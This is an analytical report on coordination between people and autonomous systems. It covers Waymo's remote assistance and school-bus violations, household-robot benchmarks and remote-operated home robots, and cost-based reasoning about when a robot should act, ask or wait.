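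The helper and the car's software can each rely too much on the other. A helper may answer less carefully because they believe the car will refuse anything dangerous, while the software may treat the helper's answer as better than its own estimate. The car's ability to reject advice is a good safeguard when the helper suggests a path, since its sensors can detect a cyclist in the way, but a weaker one when the car asks about something its sensors could not determine.

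Suppose the helper is right 95% of the time, whether or not the bus's signals are active. The car should combine a "No" with its own estimate:

| Car's estimate that the signals are active | Estimate after the helper says "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

A car that was 95% sure would therefore have an even chance of being wrong if it followed the remote worker's advice, so it should stay where it is and ask someone else. The NTSB has not published the Austin car's own estimate. If that estimate was low despite the flashing lights, the car needs better sensing. If it was high and the car still followed the advice, Waymo needs to change how the car uses advice.

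### How often would a helper be wrong?

In January 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). At an illustrative rate of 5,000 a week, there would be 20,000 encounters in four weeks. If the cars sent a question to a remote helper in one encounter out of 100, helpers would receive 200 questions. With a 5% error rate, about 10 of their answers would be wrong.

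The harm depends on what the car does with those answers and what it would have done without them. If the signals are active in all 200 cases, the results might be:

| What the car does | Times it illegally passes a bus |
|---|---|
| Follows its own guess, which is wrong 20% of the time | 40 |
| Follows one helper, who is wrong 5% of the time | 10 |
| Goes only if two helpers independently say "No" | 0.5 |
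| Stays until the signals end | 0 |

In this example, asking one helper prevents 30 of the 40 violations, so the car does better to ask than to guess. The other 10 still occur. If the software also rejected nine out of ten wrong answers, only one violation would remain, but that rejection rate would need testing too.

Waiting looks best in the table because every bus in it has active signals. A car that waits behind an empty bus parked for the morning could block the lane for hours, so it needs a way to ask for help. Two helpers who look at the same poor picture could also make the same mistake, so a second opinion could then help much less than the table suggests.

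Waymo could measure its helpers' error rate by mixing questions about recorded events, with known answers, into their normal work. It already uses recorded events in training. With 1,000 of these questions, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 mistakes and a 1% rate about 10, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. The test should include school buses with active signals that other drivers are ignoring.

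### The wider school-bus record

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before the Austin event, and some of it had a different cause. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and November 11, 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes videos in which a Waymo crossed a double yellow line at least three times. The federal regulator, NHTSA, began investigating in October after a Waymo drove past a school bus close to children who were getting off. NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

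In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation, which doesn't mention remote helpers. The software is supposed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A version released in August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car could stop for a school bus and then drive on to clear the way, because the software had wrongly classified it as blocking the bus.

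This was also a coordination failure, but a bad partner model caused it. The software predicted that the bus was trying to move, when the driver had put out the stop arm to keep everybody still. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Atlanta's count starts in May, before the new version, so the fault may not explain all of the city's cases.

Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed a fix that stops the car from prioritizing a clear path for the bus over waiting while its signals are active. The fix would not have helped on January 12 if the car accepted the remote worker's answer that there were no active signals.

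The Austin school district had documented 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo on November 20 to ask it to keep its cars off the road while pupils got on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The count reached 20 by December 1 and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB later added a March 25 violation to its investigation.

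On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

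The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Nobody outside the company can calculate the rates without the number of bus encounters before and after the fix. The total number of incidents is also confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. The two school districts' public counts include about 25 cases through November 20, 2025, and only a few after that, so NHTSA probably has many reports that those counts omit.

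It is also unclear how many of these cases involved a remote helper. Riggs, who looked into the Austin cases, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that they are "not precisely the same" and that the Waymos were not entirely at fault in all of them. NHTSA's query is meant to find what caused the later incidents. For each one, investigators would need to know whether the car sent a question to a remote helper, what answer it got and whether it would have moved without an answer.

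### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3, 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called such figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not material to its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests themselves.

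That is a fair objection to using the number of requests as a score, since a car that rarely requests help may be overconfident. But to replace the invented figures in the calculation above, outsiders need to know how many answers changed what a car did and how many of those answers were wrong.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. On February 17, five weeks after the Austin event, Waymo declined to answer publicly. The NTSB published its account of the event two weeks later.

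Waymo was the only company with helpers overseas. About half were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than a US one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and asks whether the Austin helper had a US licence or received outdated pictures over a slow connection. Neither a missing US licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation, because the worker was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the bus had been standing with its signals on while several cars went past.

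Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standards cover remote assistance. Markey plans a bill covering helpers' location, qualifications and connection delays, along with reporting requirements. The reporting rules would matter most in a case like Austin, especially if companies had to report wrong answers that their cars followed.

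The companies argue that remote helpers add human judgement in unusual situations without taking over the driving. Aurora designed its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Motional says it can use the paths its helpers have reviewed to train its system, so that its cars need less help later. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, though these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

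Waymo also points to a 2025 outside audit of its training and daily operations, which confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. Helpers who make a mistake immediately lose their certification until they retrain. This may remove careless workers, but it won't fix a misleading question, which the next worker could also answer wrongly.

Markey (2026) accepts in a letter to NHTSA that remote helpers may be an important safeguard, so the disagreement is mostly about oversight. The companies have a good case for keeping helpers, but their assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice needs published test results to support it. Similar questions arise when a helper steers a household robot, with the added difficulty that the cameras are inside someone's home.

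## Household robots that share chores with a resident

After dinner, a resident and a robot clear up four plates, four glasses and a large pan. Suppose the robot can carry dishes and put them away but can't wash them. A few minutes into the job, the kitchen might look like this:

| Items | Where they are | Next step | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plates | On the drying rack, clean | Put on the shelf | Either |
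| One plate | In the resident's hands | Wash | Resident |
| One plate, four glasses | On the table | Carry to the sink | Either |
| Pan | In the sink, soaking | Wash, but later | Resident |

The robot has to keep a record like this up to date as the resident changes the kitchen without telling it. If it doesn't detect that the resident has picked up a plate, it makes a needless trip to the table. If it loses track of the order of steps, it may shelve a dirty plate. If the record omits that only the resident can wash, the robot may leave them to do the carrying too, which it could do itself. The cooks in Overcooked could see their whole kitchen, but in a home, dishes may be out of the robot's sight behind a cupboard door or in another room.

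### A hundred thousand simulated chores

Researchers at Meta turned chores like this into a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, describe 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses with 5,819 different objects. Each task starts with an instruction in everyday English and belongs to one or more of these types:

| Type | Example | What a partner has to track |
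|---|---|---|
| Constraint-free | Move the dirty plates to the sink | Who has taken which plate |
| Spatial | Put the books side by side on the shelf | Where the other person put the last book |
| Temporal | Take the candles off the table before the plates arrive | Whether the earlier step is finished |
| Heterogeneous | Wash the dishes and then shelve them | Which steps the robot can't do |

A language model wrote the tasks, and a simulator filtered out impossible ones, such as clearing the living room of a house that has none. People corrected 1,000 of the tasks, and the model adapted these to other houses. The model also wrote a small program for each task that checks whether all the conditions for success hold. If four plates each have to be washed and shelved, there are eight conditions, so a pair that leaves one plate unwashed completes 87.5% of the task but still fails.

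In the automated tests, a language model read a text description of the house and chose the robot's next action, such as exploring a room or picking up a cup. A second language model played the person. At first, the simulator gave the robot the exact identities of the objects in view and idealised physical skills, and the pair completed 73% of the tasks. When the robot had to use learned movement skills, the figure fell to 57%, and when it also had to identify objects from its own camera images, it fell to 30%. People completed 93% of the tasks.

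Most of the gap between 30% and 93% therefore comes from grasping and seeing. A single model with the same advantages also completed 73%, so adding a partner didn't reduce the success rate. Poor coordination did slow the work, however. Two separate models, each of which had to infer what the other was doing, took 3,295 simulation steps on average, compared with 2,519 for one model working alone and 2,298 for one model controlling both bodies. The paired models often repeated work that their partner had already done or moved things unrelated to the task.

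The tasks slightly favor humans because the researchers had people try them before the tests and removed any that nobody solved in six attempts.

### Slower than one person alone

Chang and colleagues then recruited 129 people, who steered a figure through the simulated houses with a keyboard and mouse. Some did the chores alone. Others worked in pairs, with one person steering the human figure and the other the robot, and others had a robot that a language model controlled. The researchers tried a large model and a much smaller one that they had trained on the large model's successful runs:

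| Team | Tasks completed | Average steps | Share of work done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

People working with the small model needed about 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. With the large model, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.4. With either model, the chore took more steps than it did for one person alone, even though the robot did part of the work.

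If all parts of a task took equally long, a person who did 74% of the work would finish in about 2,250 steps while the robot did the rest. The human-robot teams actually took 3,443 steps, so they spent about 1,190 on something other than useful work. By the same rough calculation, two people working together spent about 570 steps this way.

Thinking time seems to be a large part of the explanation. With a simulated partner, the small and large models needed almost the same number of steps, 3,229 and 3,295. With real people, the small model was about a fifth quicker, probably because it produces its answers 8.6 times faster. People don't stop while the robot plans, so the resident may already be holding a plate by the time a slow model tells the robot to fetch it.

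Useless actions made up 13% of the actions in teams with the small model and 15% in teams of two people, so they explain less of the delay than one might expect. The teams with the small model didn't lose time at the start either. They picked up their first object after 2,165 steps, compared with 2,459 for a person alone, so a second searcher helped. The delay came afterwards, when the partners had to divide the remaining jobs. That fits the automated tests, in which the large model's success rate was 27% lower on temporal tasks and 20% lower on heterogeneous tasks than on tasks without constraints. Washing the dishes and then shelving them is both temporal and heterogeneous.

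The success rates of 91% and 92% also reflect the people more than the models. Chang and colleagues attribute them to the participants adapting to the robot's mistakes, which the simulated person could not do.

### Newer planners

In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) tested newer language models on the same kind of chore, again with models in both roles. In the hardest version, each partner has its own model and has to search for the objects. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded 77% of the time in this version, four percentage points more than the large model from 2024, but it needed 4,977 steps, compared with the older model's 3,295.

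When one o3-mini controlled both bodies in that version, it needed only 2,815 steps. When the models were told at the start where everything was, two separate o3-minis finished in 1,952 steps, compared with 2,347 for one controlling both bodies. The numbers vary widely from task to task, so these differences could shrink with more data. But they suggest that partners hinder each other mostly when neither is told what the other has found. A robot could reduce that problem by telling the resident what it has found, for example that the glasses are in the living room. Current models would probably do better, since o3-mini is old.

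Other researchers have worked on the robot's model of its partner. The system in *HINT-Plan* (2026) first infers what the person is trying to achieve and then plans the steps for both. In simulated homes, where the robot had to deliver or return items, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 36% for a vision-language model that planned without this inference. The simulated person also reached more of their own goals. However, that person always cooperated and acted in line with one goal, while a real resident may switch tasks midway, such as by leaving a plate half washed to answer the door.

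It also helps if the robot can take a spoken correction. In *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), a simulated person who comes close to the robot gives it an instruction, and the robot changes its path accordingly. With Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, the pair succeeded 80% of the time across 20 scenarios, while robots that chose individual waypoints succeeded at most 8.3% of the time. The two had already agreed on who would move which object, so they only had to keep out of each other's way.

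*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) tests a real robot that negotiates with a person over who does which step of a task. Across three tasks, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 28% for a simpler language-model system. It also required more work from the person. In one of the longer tasks, people spent 197 seconds on their share, against 21 seconds with the simpler system, which never finished that task. A resident may still find three minutes of help worthwhile if the chore gets done.

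### When a person interferes

Planning benchmarks treat picking up a plate as one command, so they don't test what happens when a resident reaches for the same plate halfway through. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot arm working beside a simulated person. The person has one of three roles: an instructor shows the robot what to do, for instance by pointing; a collaborator hands it something or moves an object with it; and an intruder disrupts the job. A resident at the sink could take all three roles within a minute by pointing at a glass, handing it to the robot and then grabbing a pan back.

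There are 13 tasks, and the researchers trained each policy on 50 variants of every task before testing it on ten others. Two of the policies, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, are vision-language-action models. π0.5 is the model that handed over bolts and screwdrivers in the chair-building study. The third, ACT, learns purely by imitating demonstrations. Their success rates were:

| Policy | Instructor | Collaborator | Intruder |
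|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 53% | 50% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 46% | 10% |
| ACT | 43% | 37% | 10% |

With an instructor, the policies often misread the cue or started before the person had finished giving it. With a collaborator, they often chose the right action but performed it too early or too late. When an intruder interfered, they frequently continued with the original plan, came too close to the person or failed to fix what the intruder had disrupted. In the intruder tasks, all three policies scored a perfect 1.0 for step order, but their safety score fell to about 0.73, from at least 0.98 in the other roles.

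The 10% success rate appears to rest on only about 30 test episodes per policy, three of them successful, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Even 27% is poor for policies that had practised every task. The simulated people also followed a fixed schedule and didn't react to the arm. A real resident who saw it still coming would probably pull back or shout, and pulling back would prevent some injuries.

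Training with simulated interference seems to help. Liu and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 to control a small physical robot arm, using 20 human demonstrations for each of three tasks, and it succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. When it was first trained on simulated versions of the tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 30. In the task with an intruder, successes rose from none in ten attempts to four.

### New homes without new partners

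In September 2026 the US company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that the robot had never seen. It had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes strict rules. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each. A towel counted as folded only if its four corners were within an inch of each other. Figure gave no credit for partial results and used the same software version in every home, without adjusting it to any of them. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the robot's training data for these tasks.

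The robot completed 56% of its attempts (237 of 420, according to Alexander Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). A version trained without Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, completed 9%. The two versions were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that training on recordings of people helps a robot cope with unfamiliar rooms and objects.

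The three tasks don't show that the robot can work with the people who live there, because none of them gave the resident a part to play. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety reasons. That rule is sensible for a test of independent work, but it leaves out everything HRIBench measures. *Helix*, Figure's page on an earlier model, does demonstrate collaborative behaviour, but the robot's partner is a second robot.

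A trial of teamwork could use the same homes and towels. The resident would fold every other towel, or take some of the toys back out of the basket because the children were still playing with them. Comparing the results with the robot's solo results would show how much of the 56% remains when the robot works with a partner.

### An expert by appointment

A home robot sold today may be operated by a person the resident can't see. The US company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit, which should make contact with people less dangerous. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO did nothing on its own when The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing it that autumn. A 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. NEO still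 took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher.

1X says customers will get a robot that does basic chores by itself. For anything more difficult, the owner books a session with one of the company's experts, who steers the robot from the United States. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the expert can connect only at the scheduled time and after the owner admits them by voice or through an app. Lighted rings on the sides of the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, and the company promises to blur any people in the picture. Owners can also mark rooms the robot must not enter.

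The rings matter for coordination as well as for privacy. A resident who has learned how NEO's own software passes a plate will find that an expert does it differently, and the change of colour warns them that the expert is now controlling the robot. The expert is also an unfamiliar partner, who may know how to load a dishwasher but not that this household keeps the big pan on the stove.

Remote help by appointment works for jobs that the owner can foresee, such as preparing for a dinner party, but less well for a misunderstanding in the middle of a job. When a Waymo car is unsure, it can send a question to a helper who is already on duty. If NEO can't tell whether a plate is clean, the expert may not be available for days, and the resident will have to sort it out. NEO learns from the remote sessions, so the same question may come up less often later.

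By November 2026, 1X's California factory was making the robots. The company said deliveries would start in 2026 in the United States and in 2027 at the earliest elsewhere. In October, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described these as company plans, not evidence that many households had the robot.

### A cleaner that can't hear

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes. It launched the service in the summer of 2026, initially charging $30 an hour. The robots are 1.32 metres tall and weigh about 35 kilograms. Software and a human operator control each robot jointly, and the operator watches through cameras on its head and wrists. According to the Greek news site Newsit, which cites a Reuters report, the robot can vacuum, mop and wipe surfaces but needs the operator's help to load or unload a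 dishwasher.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) recounts how a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the operator's equipment, so this was a breakdown unrelated to teamwork. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

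A remote operator may also fail to respond to the resident. Suppose the robot is about to knock a vase off a shelf and the resident tells it to stop. If the operator doesn't hear the resident, the robot may carry on, as the policies often did in HRIBench's intruder tasks.

A remote operator can hear a resident say "stop" only if the robot picks up the sound, the connection carries it and the operator is listening. Tau said in August that it had disabled the robots' microphones, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. While the microphones are off, the operator can't hear a spoken "stop" or household sounds such as a dripping tap.

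A working microphone would probably prevent this, so it is mainly a failure of sensing. But the resident would also have made a reasonable prediction that was wrong. People expect somebody working in the same room to hear them, and a machine with a head and two arms encourages that expectation. Protecting the household's conversations is a real reason to disable the microphones. A company that disables them should tell customers before the robot starts work that talking to it has no effect, and show them what does have an effect.

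Even when the operator hears, stopping takes time. If the person needs half a second to say the word, the signal takes 0.15 seconds each way and the operator takes one second to react, the stop command reaches the robot after 1.8 seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 0.9 metres in that time. A stop button on the robot or carried by the resident would avoid most of this delay if it worked without the operator, just as a factory robot's safety controller acts without waiting for the planning software, but as with Digit 5, the button couldn't simply cut the power.

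Tau had completed only about 200 cleanings by November, too few to rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred visits. A human operator is a safeguard only if the person beside the robot can get the operator's attention.

### A resident who can't step in

In the PARTNR trials, people made up for the robot's mistakes. Frail or disabled residents may be unable to do this, though they may have the most to gain from a robot that works well. A 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing*, as summarised by Market Business News, covered 41 studies of robots for older people. Some of the robots provided company and emotional support, and others helped with communication, physical tasks or managing health. The review reported benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. Those benefits are valuable, but they don't show that a robot can share physical chores.

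A robot putting away the dishes could see and grasp everything correctly and still go wrong by making the wrong assumptions about the resident. If it puts the clean glasses on the top shelf, where there is room, the job would pass a check like PARTNR's, but a resident in a wheelchair can't reach them. Most people would step around a dishwasher door left open while the robot fetches another plate, but somebody who walks with a frame and sees poorly could trip over it. A blind resident who always keeps the sharp knife in the same place may cut a hand if the robot tidies it into a different drawer.

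The division of work can fail in the same way. In PARTNR, washing is always a job for the person. A robot that learned this as a rule would hand a heavy wet pan to a resident with arthritis, who might drop it. The robot would need to learn what that resident can do, which may change within a day.

Timing also matters more when a resident has a tremor or slow speech. They may need several seconds to take a cup or say "stop", which gives a robot like the chair-building arm more chances to move too early. If the resident can't step back quickly, a movement that would only annoy someone else could knock them over.

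The most serious danger is a robot falling over. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* that humanoids are heavier than they look and can topple. They may then hit someone nearby while thrashing to get up, and their grippers can pinch. He would not want one near a child. The same caution seems right for an adult whose bones break easily.

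Some safeguards also work against these residents. People can bar NEO from certain rooms to protect their privacy, and many would choose the bathroom. The robot then couldn't clean there or bring a phone to someone who had fallen. An exception for emergencies would solve this only if the robot could recognise an emergency from outside the door.

Before placing such a robot in a home, its maker could test it with residents who use wheelchairs, speak softly or need time to answer, and count how often these residents manage to stop it and how often they have to undo its work. The tests should include periods when nobody has instructed the robot, because a resident who struggles to call for help may also struggle to refuse unwanted help.

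## When a robot should help without being asked

Suppose a clean pan is on the kitchen counter and the resident has gone to answer the phone. The robot can put the pan in the cupboard, where most households keep theirs. It can also interrupt the call to ask where the pan goes, or leave it on the counter.

The best choice depends on how sure the robot is and on what a mistake or an interruption would cost. Let b be the benefit of the right help, h the harm of the wrong help, c the cost of a question and p the probability that the robot's guess is right. If the resident wants help and always answers correctly, the three options are worth on average:

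acting: pb − (1 − p)h

asking: b − c

waiting: 0

Asking beats acting when b − c is greater than pb − (1 − p)h, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)(b + h) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the missed benefit plus the harm. With b = 1, h = 4 and c = 0.3, asking is better when the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.3/5, or 6%.

| Chance that the guess is right | Acting | Asking | Better choice |
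|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +0.95 | +0.70 | Act |
| 94% | +0.70 | +0.70 | Equal |
| 90% | +0.50 | +0.70 | Ask |
| 60% | −1.00 | +0.70 | Ask |

If the worst outcome is a glass on the wrong shelf (h = 0.25), the robot can act without asking as long as its chance of error is no more than 24%. If it might throw away a letter that the resident needs (h = 20), it should ask when that chance is above 1.4%. Waiting is best when the resident probably doesn't want help. If there is a one-in-five chance that they do, the average value of asking is 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the robot should leave the pan alone.

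*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, applied this kind of calculation to a program that scanned a user's email for signs of a meeting. Depending on the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, the program did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When it couldn't identify the day, it displayed the whole week. Horvitz recommends partial help like this when the program is uncertain, because the user then has less to undo. A kitchen robot could likewise dry the pan and leave it on the counter.

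People seem to decide whether to ask in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when even their best available action could turn out much worse than what they could do if they knew the answer. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot also considers how recently it last asked a question. The penalty for interrupting is high just after a question and then falls steadily, so the robot waits before asking again unless it is very unsure.

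### Why p is unreliable with a stranger

The robot has to estimate p from experience, mostly with other people. Suppose 97% of the households in its data keep the big pan in the cupboard. Acting averages 0.85 across many homes, against 0.70 for asking, so the robot acts. But in a home where the pan belongs on the stove, the same guess loses 4 every evening.

One question on the first evening would prevent this. If the robot remembers the answer for a hundred evenings, the penalty for asking averages 0.003 an evening. The formula undervalues questions at the start of a partnership because it treats every decision as a single event.

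A robot can't rely on its own stated confidence either. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, showed six small vision-language models images of a simulated robot arm that had just failed at a task, and asked them why it failed. For dropped objects, one model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 every time. Another always reported 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. Several models also requested help from a simulated person just as often when the penalty for asking was ten times as high. Larger models may do better.

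Asking a simulated person raised accuracy from 40% or less to between 70% and 81%, which was about as accurate as the person. But when the person answered in everyday words, such as saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Sometimes the robot doesn't need to ask. A simple classifier found the cause of a dropped object 99% of the time using the robot's force sensors, compared with 55% at best using its camera.

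The robot may also mishear the reply. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot helped 12 adults find hidden objects and seriously misheard 6.4% of what they said. If a robot acts on a wrong answer that often, asking in the pan example is better than acting without asking only when the chance of error exceeds about 12%, twice the earlier threshold.

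Even a good estimate of p can become outdated once the robot starts to help, because the resident changes their routine in response. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested robots that move household objects without being told what the person wants. Two earlier methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 against fixed recordings of human routines. When a language model played a person who could accept, undo or change what the robot did, the same methods scored 0.22 and 0.002. For every 100 actions the person would have taken alone, the worse method added about 160.

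Patel and Chernova's own method infers a person's goals, such as making breakfast, and temporarily avoids repeating a placement the person has just rejected. It saved about 18 actions in every 100, while the person had to correct the position of objects in another 12. A robot given knowledge of the future saved 44. A language model simulated the people, and real people may adapt differently.

### Bricks that arrive unasked

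In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) asked 18 adults to build a seven-layer tower of coloured toy bricks. Participants saw the order of the colours for 30 seconds, then had to work from memory. Each layer needed four bricks of one colour. Three were within reach, but the builder had to stand up to fetch the fourth from across the table.

Each participant built one tower alone, one with a small wheeled robot that helped on request, and one with a proactive robot. The proactive robot set off for the fourth brick in a layer as soon as the builder had placed the first. It also flashed red and said "Error" when the colour was wrong.

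People worked fastest alone, and their speed did not differ significantly between the two robots. Builders who worked alone kept moving, while those with a robot often waited for it. Yet 12 of the 18 preferred the proactive robot, and 14 found it the most useful. Five preferred the robot that waited for a request, saying they wanted control, and one preferred to work alone.

The robot saved each participant up to seven trips round the table. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the physical demand at 3.2 when working alone and 1.6 with the proactive robot. They were less reliable at judging their own accuracy. They made 6 errors alone but thought they had made 12, and with the on-request robot they made 10 but thought they had made 6. Each condition always used its own colour pattern, so some of the difference in errors may be because one pattern was harder to remember.

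A hidden operator steered the robot, and every layer needed a fourth brick, so its guess was almost never wrong. The study therefore shows how much people like well-timed, correct help, but not whether they would still like a robot that brought the wrong brick one time in ten. Arreghini and colleagues describe an earlier study by Baraglia and colleagues in which people also worked best with a proactive robot, but most wanted to decide when it helped.

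### A third voice in the room

A robot that talks can interrupt two people who are already working well together. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with four puzzles and a child-sized humanoid robot. For half the pairs, the robot spoke only to pass on scheduled hints or to answer when somebody said its name. For the other half, it responded to everything anyone said and spoke up after 90 seconds without an interaction.

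Pairs had 98 interactions per session with the proactive robot and 29 with the reactive one. Much of this difference follows from the design, since the proactive robot treated every remark as addressed to it. Despite the extra talk, fewer pairs solved the room with the proactive robot (10 of 14) than with the reactive one (13 of 14).

That difference could easily be due to chance. Vitry and colleagues report a p-value of 0.077, which matches a test that treats the 56 participants as independent. But partners succeed or fail together, so the test should compare the 28 pairs, which gives a p-value of about 0.33.

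The results varied with experience. Participants who had used language models before solved the second puzzle in about 10 minutes with the reactive robot and 15 with the proactive one. The robot had no special knowledge of that puzzle, so its interruptions may have been mostly a distraction. On the third puzzle, people with experience of robots were faster with the proactive one. Several groups also did better with the proactive robot on the fourth puzzle, but the researchers suspect this is because only the best of the slower pairs got that far.

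Overall ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly. People new to robots rated the proactive one more competent, while those with experience rated the reactive one more intelligent. The researchers made many comparisons within small groups, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, a single default is unlikely to suit everyone, and the two people in a pair may want different things from the same robot.

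### When to ask as people and homes change

A household robot will work with the same people for months, so what it learns one day should let it ask fewer questions the next. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Each day had twelve hourly steps, starting at 9 a.m. In each step, the robot saw the person begin an activity and had to work out their goal and what would help. It could ask about either before acting, up to a daily limit.

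The researchers varied who and what the robot already knew:

| Person | Home | What the robot's memory is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Habits and the location of objects |
| Same | Changes daily | Habits |
| Three people in rotation | Same | The location of objects, and habits when a person returns |
| Three people in rotation | Changes | Habits when a person returns, and anything that people or homes have in common |

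One method for deciding when to ask closely resembles the pan calculation. The robot learns to estimate the chance that it needs an answer, and asks when that chance exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error. With penalties of 0.3 for a question and 5 for an error, the threshold is again 6%. In another method, the robot learns by trial and error. It earns the full reward for acting correctly without a question and slightly less for asking when necessary. It loses a little for a needless question and much more for a wrong guess.

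Robots that could ask generally did better than those that always guessed, and they performed more steadily when the person or the home changed. The two learned methods often asked a lot early on and less as they gathered experience. A method that only showed a language model two worked examples asked the most. It identified the immediate task well but was weaker at working out what the person wanted overall. More cautious methods asked too little and acted while still unsure.

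He and colleagues score the trade-off as accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. This formula fixes how much a question counts against the robot, and a household might weigh questions differently. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks in half the steps scores 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. One that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores higher, at 0.60, although it makes twice as many mistakes. With the penalties in the pan example, the robot that asks does better, averaging −0.15 per step compared with −1.0 for the one that never asks.

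The simulated people also always answered truthfully and gave the robot exactly the information it needed. A real resident might give a vague answer such as "the usual place", so the experiment probably overstates how useful it is to ask.

### Carrying a box together

Two people carrying a table round a corner don't need to say much, because each can feel what the other is doing. The table pushes back against one person when the other slows down, and twists in their hands when the other starts to turn. A robot can measure the same pushes and twists with a force sensor at its wrist, but it can't always tell what they mean. A tug to the left may mean that the person is starting to turn or that they are shifting their grip.

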